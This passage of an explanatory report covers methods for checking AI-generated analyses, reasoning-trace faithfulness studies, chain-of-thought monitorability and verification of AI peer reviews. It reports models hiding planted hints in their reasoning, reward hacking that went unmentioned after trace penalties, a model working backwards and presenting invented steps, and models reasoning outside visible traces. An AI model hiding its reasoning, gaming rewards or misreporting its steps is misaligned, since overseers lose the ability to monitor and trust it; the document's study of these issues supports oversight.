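Their main example starts with a real conversation in which a user asked Google's Gemini where international shoppers on mobile devices ran into difficulty. Gemini wrote and ran some code, singled out South Africa and reported that the main drop-off came between the cart and the checkout, "where 31.30% of users abandon their sessions". It is unclear from this sentence whether that means 31.3% of all these shoppers or of those who had put something in their cart. The answer was in the code, but one part calculated the share who added an item and another calculated the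 share who checked out.

Law and colleagues give the agent a set of nine ready-made operations, such as selecting sessions by country or measuring how many reach each stage of a purchase. The agent uses these to build a *reference table*, which works like a pivot table in a spreadsheet:

1. The agent adds a row for a group of sessions, here those on mobile devices.
2. It filters the row to sessions from South Africa.
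3. It adds a column for a calculation, here the share of sessions that reach each of four events: viewing a page, adding to the cart, checking out and buying.
4. The software runs the calculation and stores the steps and the results together in one cell. Each result has its own identifier. The share who added to the cart, 67.3%, is "cell-0-0-6", and the share who checked out, 36%, is "cell-0-0-7".
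5. The agent writes its answer and puts a hidden tag around each figure with the identifiers it depends on. The tag around 31.3% contains the first identifier minus the second.

A reader who hovers over 31.3% sees the two filters, the four events and the subtraction. Per 1,000 sessions, the numbers are:

673 added to the cart − 360 checked out = 313 dropped out
313 ÷ 1,000 = 31.3% of all sessions
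313 ÷ 673 = 46.5% of sessions with something in the cart

The subtraction shows that Gemini's 31.3% is a percentage of all South African mobile sessions. A manager who read it as the share of carts abandoned would have underestimated that share by about a third.

The trace also reveals two problems that Law and colleagues do not discuss. First, the sentence refers to "users", but the calculation counts sessions, so a shopper who visited three times is counted three times. Second, the word "main" is doubtful. If every session includes a page view, 327 of the 1,000 sessions ended before anything went into the cart, which is more than the 313 lost between cart and checkout. The drop between cart and checkout is larger only as a share of the sessions that reached the previous stage (46.5% against 32.7%). The agent could have tagged "main" too, since the tags can express comparisons, but in the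 example it tagged only the number.

Because the software does the calculation and records it, a cell accurately shows how its own results were produced. The model still chooses which cell to tag and types the figure itself, and Law and colleagues do not measure how often it tags the right cell. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) provides some encouraging evidence from an earlier system, SymGen, in which the model writes the name of a data field in place of a number and software fills in the value. More than 99% of the references in SymGen's basketball summaries named the right field. But SymGen worked from finished match statistics, whereas an agent that builds a reference table also has to choose the filters and calculations.

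Software can also check the figure a model types before anyone sees it. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes that the program displaying the answer compare each tagged number with the stored record and mark only those that match. Unmarked numbers count as unverified, and the model cannot add marks itself. If the World Bank's figure for growth in the Philippines is 5.7% and the model writes 6%, the number gets a mark only if the rules allow rounding to a whole number. The program does not check the surrounding words, so a correctly copied figure could get a mark in a sentence about the wrong country.

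Linking a figure to the calculation behind it helps a reader find errors in the analysis but does not prevent them. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can link every number in a paper to its formula, then to a table, an output file and the lines of code that produced it. The team checked ten papers that the system had written on topics of its own choosing and found fundamental errors in two. One contained a faulty analysis, and the other drew the wrong conclusions from a correct one.

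### How people judged the figures

Law and colleagues ran two online experiments with 90 people each, all of whom did some data analysis at work and had used chatbots. Everyone rated ten statements about an online shop on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). A third saw a panel, called a "citation" in the paper, with the steps and results behind each figure. Another third saw commented Python code and its output, and the rest saw only the statements.

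Every statement in the first experiment was correct, but four of the ten in the second were wrong. Two of these misreported a correct result, for example by changing "1,844 times higher" to "over 2,000 times higher". The other two came from an analysis with a missing filter. For example, a claim about shoppers aged 45 to 70 was based on data for all ages.

| Mean rating, −3 to +3 | Citations | Code | Neither |
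|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: accuracy of the statements, all correct | 2.55 | 2.44 | 0.93 |
| Experiment 1: own understanding of the agent's steps | 2.40 | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Experiment 2: accuracy of the six correct statements | 2.79 | 2.40 | 1.11 |
| Experiment 2: accuracy of the four wrong statements | −2.17 | 0.03 | 1.63 |
| Experiment 2: overall reliability of the chatbot | 0.77 | 1.80 | 1.37 |

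People who saw either citations or code rated correct statements much higher than people who saw neither, and the difference between citations and code was not statistically significant. For wrong statements, that difference was large and statistically significant. People who saw neither rated wrong statements slightly higher than correct ones, which suggests that they had little basis for judging them.

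In the citation condition, the researchers coloured each wrong figure red and highlighted the inconsistency in the panel, but the code had no such marks. The rating of −2.17 therefore measures how people respond to an error that someone has already found for them, and the gap for wrong statements does not show that people trace errors better with citations. Red marks without the panel might have worked as well, and no group saw the panel without the red marks. In the SymGen study, where nobody marked the errors, links made checking faster but did not help people find more mistakes.

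The code condition is better evidence of what people can find on their own. Those who saw code rated correct statements at 2.40 and wrong ones at 0.03, which is near the middle of the scale. They made this distinction even though 16 of the 30 were beginners or had no coding experience. The code seems to have helped, but it left many people unsure about false statements.

The red marks were also always correct, because the researchers had planted the errors themselves. In the fact-checking tool that Law and colleagues propose, a second agent would have to find the errors, and it could miss some or flag correct figures. The panel was already open beside each statement, so the experiments don't show how many people would choose to open it. Law and Li work at Adaptive Machines, a San Francisco company, which may give them a commercial interest in the method. The other three authors are at the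 Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

### Ranking sources by influence

A recommendation often draws on several tools, and a reader may want to know which mattered most. Asking the model is an unreliable way to find out. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model named the sentences its answer depended on. In roughly half of the cases, the model did not give the same answer when it was given only those sentences.

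Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Visible Reasoning*, propose to rank the sources without asking the model. After a run has finished, separate software goes through the log, picks out the result of each tool and finds the model's reasoning steps above it in the tree of parents and children. It then turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how similar the embeddings are. The score for a tool result combines four signals:

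score = 0.40 × FA + 0.30 × AVG + 0.20 × PERSIST + 0.10 × DEPTH

- FA is the similarity between the tool result and the final answer.
- AVG is the average similarity between the tool result and the reasoning steps above it.
- PERSIST is the share of those steps whose similarity is above 0.30.
- DEPTH is 1 ÷ (1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of those steps.

If the log has no reasoning steps above a result, the software drops AVG and PERSIST and changes the weights to 0.80 for FA and 0.20 for DEPTH. This happened in the main example, in which an agent advises an invented student on a career. The student's social media profile had an FA of 0.68 and a DEPTH of 1:

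0.80 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.744

That put it at the top, labeled "High". But any result with no reasoning steps above it gets the same 0.20 for DEPTH, so the order of these results depends only on how closely each one resembles the answer.

A source's similarity to an answer is a poor guide to whether it influenced that answer. Suppose the Tarnbrook model had opened a leaflet praising night buses and ignored it. The leaflet could score highly because it uses the same words as the memo, while the spreadsheet that the 80% came from might score lower because it is mostly rows of times. Anbalagan and colleagues acknowledge that their scores "are not causal attribution", but they also present an experiment as confirmation that the ranking reflects what the answer depended on.

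In that experiment, they removed the top-ranked tool, ran the agent again and measured how similar the new answer was to the original. Then they did the same with the bottom-ranked tool.

| Scenario | Similarity to the original answer without the top tool | Without the bottom tool |
|---|---|---|
| Career advice | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Investment | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Travel | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Removing the top-ranked tool changed the answer more than removing the bottom-ranked one in all three scenarios, but a random ranking would produce this result one time in eight. Anbalagan and colleagues did not test the tools in the middle of the ranking or report how much the answer changes when the agent reruns with every tool in place. In the investment scenario, they conclude from the ranking that company finances drove the advice more than the news did, although the four scores ran only from 0.66 to 0.70.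 The test is also partly circular because a tool ranks highly when its content resembles the answer, so removing it is likely to take that content out and make the new answer less similar to the original.

Rerunning the agent without a source is more informative than the score, and the proposed interface has a button for this. Without the social media profile, the agent recommended becoming a data scientist instead of a policy analyst, which is direct evidence that the profile affected the advice. In a trial with 50 people, 46 gave the ranking a thumbs-up for helping them understand and trust the recommendation. The trial had no comparison group and did not measure whether anyone spotted a mistake. All seven authors work at Amazon Web Services, whose platform supplied the prototype's models.

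Removing a tool to measure its effect can also mislead if the tool does more than one job. In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers questions from databases. One of its tools translated the agent's requests into database code and also revealed the real names of the tables and columns. On one set of tasks, removing the tool lowered the success rate by only 6.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They then replaced it with a simple lookup that gave the names but translated nothing, and the success rate was 18.3 points higher than with the original tool. Providing the names raised the success rate by 24.9 points and the translation lowered it by 18.3, so the two effects largely cancelled out.

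*AgentSHAP* (2025) removes tools in many combinations and averages each tool's contribution, much as ContextCite does with sentences. This gives a fairer ranking when tools overlap, but it takes many runs and still treats each tool as a single unit.

### The punctuality figure again

None of these rankings would reveal the mistake in statement (c), because the spreadsheet was the right source and did produce the figure. Checking only the value would also miss it, since the division is correct.

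A reference table would give a councillor a better chance of catching the error. If she hovered over "80%", she would see a row for all 1,000 trips and a column dividing the 800 on-time trips by that total. She would still have to notice that a step was missing, which is harder than noticing a wrong one. The word "night" in the memo is the clue, since nothing in the panel limits the trips to night buses. If she asked for the calculation again with that filter, the new cell would show the correct figure of 65%.

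## Whether a model's stated reasoning shows how it reached its answer

A councillor who found that the punctuality figure included daytime buses might want to know why the model left out the filter. The code records the calculation but not why the model chose it. She could look for a reason in three texts, which are easy to confuse because each reads like someone thinking aloud.

The reasoning trace might contain a line such as "the sheet lists the trial's trips, so divide on-time trips by all trips", which would suggest that the model had assumed every trip in the spreadsheet was by night bus. The reasoning summary might shorten that line to "Calculated punctuality from the spreadsheet", which leaves out the evidence of that assumption. If she asked the model about the filter afterwards, a post-hoc explanation such as "I overlooked the time of day" would be consistent with the result however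 the model had reached it.

Most commercial products now show users at most a summary of the model's reasoning, though some used to show more. In *Massive Regression*, a user of AI Studio, Google's site for developers, complained that the site no longer showed Gemini's detailed thinking process.

A summary of a reasoning trace can leave out influences on the answer beyond those the trace already omits. If traces mention an influence in 70% of the cases where it mattered, and the summarising model keeps half of those mentions, the reader sees the influence in only 35% of cases. Nearly all the research below examines raw traces, so its results are closer to an upper limit on what a summary reveals than to an estimate.

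### Planting a hint

Researchers cannot simply look up what caused an answer and compare it with the trace. Instead, they introduce a cause of their own:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

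The score is a simple ratio:

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

The same test would work on the Tarnbrook memo. The council could run its request many times with the sentence "the council leader hopes to keep the buses" and many times without it. If the model usually recommended keeping the service when the sentence was included and ending it when it was not, then the sentence affected the recommendation, and a trace that covered only safety and punctuality would have left that out.

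Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which reasoned step by step only when prompted to. One version of the prompt began with solved examples whose right answer was always option A. One question asked whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Normally the model reasoned that Rooney is a footballer and that players shoot from outside the 18-yard box, so the sentence was plausible. When the prompt included the slanted examples and option A for this question was "implausible", the model reasoned that the phrase was uncommon in football and chose A. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations for answers that followed a bias like this one, and only one mentioned the bias.

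Two years later, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason before answering. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, an answer key hidden in the question's metadata, and a note that the answer came from unauthorised access to the key. The team adjusted for answers that switched to the hinted option by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so the omissions were not due to brevity.

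They then trained a model in settings where following a planted hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings its traces mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Rewarding the model for correct answers to hard problems made its traces more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

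*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the widest replication so far, tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open models with 498 questions. The five kinds that consisted of added text switched 10,276 answers, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of these cases (69.7%). Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to model size or trace length.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double its result in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The definition matters a great deal, as two ways of scoring the same traces show. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the other, software first searched for phrases that suggest acknowledgement, and three other models judged only the traces that had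 none.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
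| Unauthorised access to the key revealed this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

If a model notes the professor's view, says it will work out the answer independently, and then reaches the professor's answer, the phrase search counts the trace as faithful because it mentions the professor. A judge looking for dependence may not, and the judge's stricter test is better for a reader who wants to know what drove the answer. Young also reports a companion study of the same cases, in which two of the scoring methods agreed on the professor hints barely more often than chance. Readers can therefore learn little from a faithfulness percentage without knowing how it was scored.

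Unlike Anthropic's team, Young counts every switch to the hinted option as an effect of the hint. Some of those answers would have changed without the hint, and a trace that didn't mention it would be accurate in those cases, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

Young also searched for the phrases separately in the traces and in the final answers. On average, they appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but the answer format may also explain the gap. The prompt asked for exactly one option, and a short reply that names an option and gives a reason has little room to describe how the model chose it. In either case, someone who reads only the answer misses most of what the trace contains about the hint.

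Whether a model acknowledges an influence also depends on the kind of influence. Cornish and Rogers' study of 445 logic puzzles, cited by Young, found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The source of a correct answer may therefore be harder to find in a reasoning trace than the source of a bad one.

Researchers can look for unfaithful reasoning without planting artificial hints by checking whether a model contradicts itself. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one place is further south than another, and then the same question with the places reversed. A model that argues for "yes" both times, often by changing its facts or standards, probably had a bias towards "yes" that was missing from its stated reasoning. This happened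 in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on.

The same Claude model did not mention three-quarters of the hints in Anthropic's study, but that is compatible with a low rate of contradictions. The hint test counts only cases in which an outside influence changed the answer. The contradiction test counts all pairs, most of which contain no such influence, and it misses any hidden influence that leaves the two answers consistent. The low rate suggests that unfaithful reasoning of this kind is rare on ordinary factual questions. It offers little reassurance when a request contains a strong hint about the answer the person wants, as is common when people commission an analysis.

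### Cutting and editing the trace

Another way to test a trace is to alter it, as Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did with Claude models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut traces short and made the model answer at once, inserted mistakes and let the model continue, reworded the text, or replaced it with meaningless filler.

Suppose a model calculates punctuality correctly with this trace: "There were 400 night trips. 260 of them were on time. 260 ÷ 400 = 65%." A researcher changes 260 to 300, deletes the last sentence and lets the model continue. If it answers 75%, it is working from the numbers in the trace. If it still answers 65%, it may have taken the number of on-time trips from the spreadsheet, in which case the answer did not depend on the trace.

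Lanham and colleagues summarised the cutting test by measuring how often the model kept its original answer when shown different amounts of the trace. The figures below are invented examples for two sets of questions with four-step traces.

| Steps kept | Same answer, hard sums | Same answer, easy facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 96% |
| 1 | 45% | 97% |
| 2 | 60% | 98% |
| 3 | 90% | 99% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

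If these percentages are plotted as a curve, the area above it measures how much the answers depended on the trace. The area is about 0.34 for the sums and 0.02 for the facts, where the model hardly needed the trace. Lanham and colleagues found a similar spread in real tasks. Writing out the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three of their eight tasks. On most tasks, the largest models depended on their traces less than a medium-sized one did.

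The answer may stay unchanged because the model corrected the planted mistake without comment, or because it worked out the answer internally by the same steps it wrote down. In the second case, the trace would be accurate but unnecessary.

A changed answer also leaves room for doubt, because a trace can affect the answer and still omit what influenced the trace. In the Rooney example, the sentence about the phrase being uncommon in football may well have led the model to answer "implausible". If editing that sentence changed the answer, the trace would pass this test. It would still fail the hint test, because it doesn't mention the slanted examples that influenced which sentence the model wrote. Neither test alone detects both traces that don't affect the answer and traces that omit an influence on it.

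One way around this is to compute the answer directly from the stated reasoning. Lyu and colleagues proposed Faithful CoT, a system in which a model translates a question into code and a separate program runs the code to get the answer. The code therefore shows how the answer was calculated, as do the reference tables that store a chatbot's calculations. But it does not explain why the model translated the question that way. Young points out that the method does not extend to open-ended questions that cannot be put into code, which would include whether Tarnbrook should keep its buses.

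### Reasoning that the model does not write down

The hints in these studies were easy to use. A model can copy "the answer is C" without written working, so it is not very surprising when the trace omits the hint. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, pursued this objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. They disguised the hints so that a model had to do several steps of calculation to decode them. The models then almost always did the decoding in the trace. On this view, a trace is most informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing.

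Many AI developers now care less about whether a reasoning trace is complete than about its *monitorability*, which is how well a reader can tell from it what the model is doing, such as cheating on a task. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a set of tests for this in *Monitoring Monitorability*. They reported that monitoring traces had been effective at detecting misbehaviour, but warned that it might not stay effective if training changes or models grow larger.

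By late 2026, there was evidence for that warning. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked at what makes OpenAI's models better at reasoning without a trace. One factor was *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For a text of *T* tokens, it is:

perplexity = P(x₁, …, x_T)^(−1/T)

A model that gives every token in a text a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to 1/2 lowers the perplexity to 2. OpenAI's models with lower perplexity after *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, were better at reasoning without writing it down. Some changes to the models' design also improved this ability. Since lower perplexity is a central aim of pretraining, ordinary progress tends to make written reasoning less necessary.

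The same team studied how well models can control what appears in their traces when asked to. Later reinforcement learning could increase this ability, as could training on text written by other models. The trend varies across companies. According to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its traces better than any current model, but nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark for measuring it did not exist yet.

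Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write an accurate account of how it solved it, and a model's ability to hide something is not evidence that it does. They still expect traces to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and asks all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models.

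The issue had already become public in September, when *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote both the OpenAI study and a 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, according to its pre-release tests of models.

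### How training can change the trace

Training can also change a trace directly, if developers reward or penalise what it contains. Google found an example of this by accident. A *reward hack* is a way of scoring well in training without doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty meant to discourage such shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results:

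- Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces.
- Signs of reward hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%.
- The share of hacks that the trace did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs, say from 100 to 126, the number the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

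Such accidents do not always have a large effect. OpenAI also graded some models' written reasoning by mistake, and concluded after an investigation that this was unlikely to have had much effect on monitorability. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, found that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised. The damage probably depends on how strongly the grading influences the trace and for how long, but two incidents are too few to show how much grading it takes to do damage.

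Training may also be able to improve traces. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its trace is informative about its output. They measure this by *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(output; trace) = H(output) − H(output | trace)

H stands for uncertainty. If a model is equally likely to recommend keeping or ending the night buses, the uncertainty is one bit. If the trace always shows which it will recommend, knowing the trace removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is one bit. The method made traces easier to monitor in three models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. In models that researchers hadn't altered this way, it made the trace more relevant to the final answer.

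An informative trace can still be incomplete. Suppose the sentence about the council leader's hopes tips the model towards keeping the buses, but the trace contains only arguments about safety. Those arguments point clearly to "keep", so the trace predicts the recommendation perfectly and would get the maximum score for mutual information, even though it omits the leader's influence.

### Looking inside the model

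The tests so far treat the model as a closed box and compare what goes in with what comes out. An *attribution graph* is a partial map of the steps inside the model that led to a particular token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic explain the method in *Circuit Tracing*:

1. Researchers train a second network to imitate parts of the model using millions of *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a number near 60 or a number that ends in 6.
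2. They run a prompt and record which features are active.
3. They calculate how strongly each active feature pushes the others, and the next token, up or down. This gives a graph in which the features are points and their effects are arrows.
4. They remove the weak arrows and group related features together.
5. They go back to the original model, switch off a group of features, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

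Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One prompt was the sum 36 + 59, which the graph shows the model calculating along separate paths at the same time. One path estimates the result at roughly 92. Another uses only the final digits to determine that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining these results gives 95.

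When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method also gives 95, but the graph shows that the model used a different one. This is probably because the model learned to add by predicting the results of sums, but learned to explain addition from explanations people had written. Nothing in its training required its explanation to match the method it used.

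This was a post-hoc explanation, but the researchers found a similar mismatch in reasoning that came before the answer. They asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23423 by five and round down, and mentioned that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model could not calculate the cosine of such a large number without a tool, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. In the graph, the 0.8 depended on the 4 in the prompt. The model had worked backwards from 4 to get 0.8, then presented 0.8 as the first step.

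An attribution graph is an imperfect record of how the model reached its answer. The second network only approximates the model, so each graph includes *error nodes*, which represent activity that the features do not capture. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model drew on at each point and does not explain why, which is sometimes the interesting part. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding a graph took them a few hours even for prompts of a few dozen words, and each graph covers only one of the hundreds of tokens in a memo. A path's absence from the graph is also weak evidence that the model didn't use it, because the path may run through a part of the model's activity that the graph does not capture.

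The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can apply it only to open models. For now, it works better for showing that a particular kind of explanation can be wrong than for checking the explanation a customer has just received.

### Checking a trace as an argument

A common reply is that a trace can be useful without being faithful, because readers can judge a model's reasoning by its steps, as they would judge a proof without knowing how the mathematician found it. The cosine example partly supports this. Anybody with a calculator can find that the cosine of 23423 is about 0.755 in radians or 0.921 in degrees, so the model's 0.8 is wrong in both cases. The correct final answer is 3 in radians and 4 in degrees, so if the number is in degrees, the model would have reached the right answer from a false step. The reader can find all of this without an attribution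 graph and without knowing that the model worked backwards.

The reply holds when the text contains everything the conclusion depends on and the reader can check each step. This is true of the divisions that gave 21 as the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and of a proof that software has verified line by line. The source of such an argument does not matter, because checking it would reveal any missing or faulty step.

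Reasoning summaries often fail this condition because the summarising model may have cut the step that contains the mistake. A reader who finds a gap in a summary cannot tell whether the original reasoning had the same gap or the summarising model left something out.

The reply is weaker for judgements. Suppose the trace behind the Tarnbrook recommendation gives four reasons to keep the buses, and the councillor finds that all four are true and relevant. If the sentence about the leader's hopes led the model to generate only reasons in favour, she has checked only one side of the case. No step in the trace is wrong, but the points against are missing. She would have to look for them herself, just as she would have to search beyond a memo's links for a study that the memo left out.

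Checking the stated arguments also fails when the reader wants to know what the model will do next time. Someone who believes that Claude 3.5 Haiku carries the 1 would expect it to make a schoolchild's mistakes, such as forgetting to carry and answering 85. A model that combines an estimate with a final digit could go wrong in other ways. If the council plans to use the same system for its next ten memos, it needs to know whether the leader's preferences affect the recommendations. Checking the arguments in one memo would not settle that, but rerunning the request several times without the sentence about those preferences would give some evidence.

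## Tracing a critique to what it criticises

Before relying on the Tarnbrook memo, the councillor could ask a second model to criticise it. She would have to check the critique too, since the second model can also make mistakes.

### Passage, standard and inference

To check a criticism, a reader needs to know which passage it refers to, what standard the critic applied, and how the critic got from one to the other. For three possible criticisms of the memo, these would be:

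| Criticism | Passage | Standard | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The punctuality figure is wrong | Statement (c) | A figure for night buses should count only night trips | The 80% comes from all 1,000 trips, and 600 of those were in the daytime |
| The memo leaves out the cost | None; the reader needs the whole memo | A council should know what a service costs before making it permanent | None of the five statements gives a cost |
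| The case for keeping the buses is weak | Statements (b), (c) and (e) | The benefits should be large enough to justify a permanent service | With the errors corrected, the benefits look too small |

Any of these parts can be wrong. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One expert found that Gemini 3.0 had misquoted a paper and then called the misquoted claim incorrect, so the quoted passage was wrong. In its review of another paper, Gemini compared sentences about different parts of a process, so its inference failed even if it quoted both correctly. A critic can also apply an unsuitable standard, for example by faulting a purely mathematical paper for lacking experiments.

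Some criticisms are factual claims that a reader can settle by looking at the text. An example from reviews of machine-learning papers is "no ablation is reported", where an *ablation* is an experiment that removes one component of a system to see how much it contributed. Others are judgements, such as "the novelty is limited". Many sentences contain both, as in "the evaluation is weak because no ablation is reported". Splitting that sentence lets a reader agree that the ablation is missing and still think the paper didn't need one.

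As with the memo's recommendation, no passage can directly support a judgement, but a critic can still show what the judgement depends on. A critic who writes "the novelty is limited" can do this by naming the earlier work and saying what it had already done.

### Claims that something is missing

A reader can confirm that a paper reports an ablation by finding one passage, but to confirm that it reports none, she has to search the whole paper, including the appendices and supplementary files, for an ablation under any name, such as "component analysis". An LLM critic has no passage to cite when it claims that an ablation is missing, so the most useful trace would be a record of which parts of the paper it read and which words it searched for.

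AI reviewers sometimes wrongly claim that a paper is missing content. The experts in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* recorded three cases in which a model missed content in the supplementary information (SI), including scan settings that one expert called "very detailed in the SI". *TADDLE* (2026), which describes software for detecting deficient AI reviews, lists false claims of missing content among the factual errors the software looks for.

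One possible cause is that the model never received the part of the paper that it reports as missing. The system that Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built for *Beyond Imitation* reads at most ten pages of a paper's main text. A smaller model summarises the appendix, partly to stop the reviewing model from raising a problem that the appendix already resolves. If the summary leaves out an ablation, the reviewing model could still report that the paper lacks one.

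A second model can catch such mistakes only if it has the paper. AAAI-26, an AI conference, gave every main-track submission an AI review and used another model to check those reviews for problems. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), the checking model did not receive the papers. It could detect contradictions within a review, but it could not check whether an ablation was really missing.

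### Checking a review against the paper

Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Peerify*, describe a system that checks reviewers' claims against the paper under review:

1. A small model splits the review into atomic claims.
2. The software divides the paper into passages and retrieves the ten that best match each claim.
3. A model reads the claim and the passages and assigns one of four labels.

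The labels apply the same idea of support as for citations, with the reviewed paper as the source:

- *Supported*: a reviewer states that the authors tested their method on a certain dataset, and the paper reports that test.
- *Partially Supported*: a reviewer states that the method beat all its rivals, but the paper shows that it beat most of them.
- *Not Supported*: a reviewer states that there is no ablation, but the paper has a section on one.
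- *Not Determined*: the paper cannot settle the claim, perhaps because the claim is vague or depends on other work.

The system returns the passages along with the label, so an editor can check the decision. This works well for claims about what a paper contains, but less well for claims that something is missing. Ten passages with a median length of 133 words cover only a small part of a paper, so finding no ablation in them is weak evidence that the paper has none. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues acknowledge that no passage supports a claim like "no ablation is reported".

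The labelling and checking instructions also treat claims about missing content inconsistently. The models that produced one set of reference labels were told to mark a correct claim that a comparison was missing as "Supported". The checking model had no such instruction, and its prompt told it to answer "Not Determined" if the relevant evidence was absent and nothing contradicted the claim. A checker could therefore follow its instructions and still be scored as wrong.

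The benchmark has 800 claims from reviews for NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2024, two large machine-learning conferences. Two people also labelled 300 of these by hand. For comparison, there are 500 claims from the papers themselves. The table gives the range of accuracy across five fairly small models and four retrieval methods. The last column, calculated from the published label counts, gives the score for always choosing the most common label.

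| Claims and the source of their labels | Accuracy | Always choosing the most common label |
|---|---|---|
| 500 taken from the papers, all supported | 74% to 90% | 100% |
| 300 from reviews, labelled by people | 23% to 34% | 36% |
| 800 from reviews, labelled from the authors' replies | 23% to 32% | 39% |
| 800 from reviews, labelled from the papers | 21% to 51% | 45% |

The large fall from the first row to the second is hard to interpret. Every claim in the first row is supported, so that test doesn't measure whether a model can catch a false one. On the claims labelled by people, none of the 20 combinations did as well as a program that always answered "Partially Supported".

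Poor retrieval does not explain much of the fall. When the models received whole papers instead of ten passages, the best score on human-labelled claims was still only 38%. Factual claims were also not clearly easier than subjective ones. The two models that labelled claims from the authors' replies disagreed on 41% of the factual claims and 38% of the subjective ones. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues suggest this is because settling a factual claim can require finding one detail in a long paper.

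### What an author's reply can show

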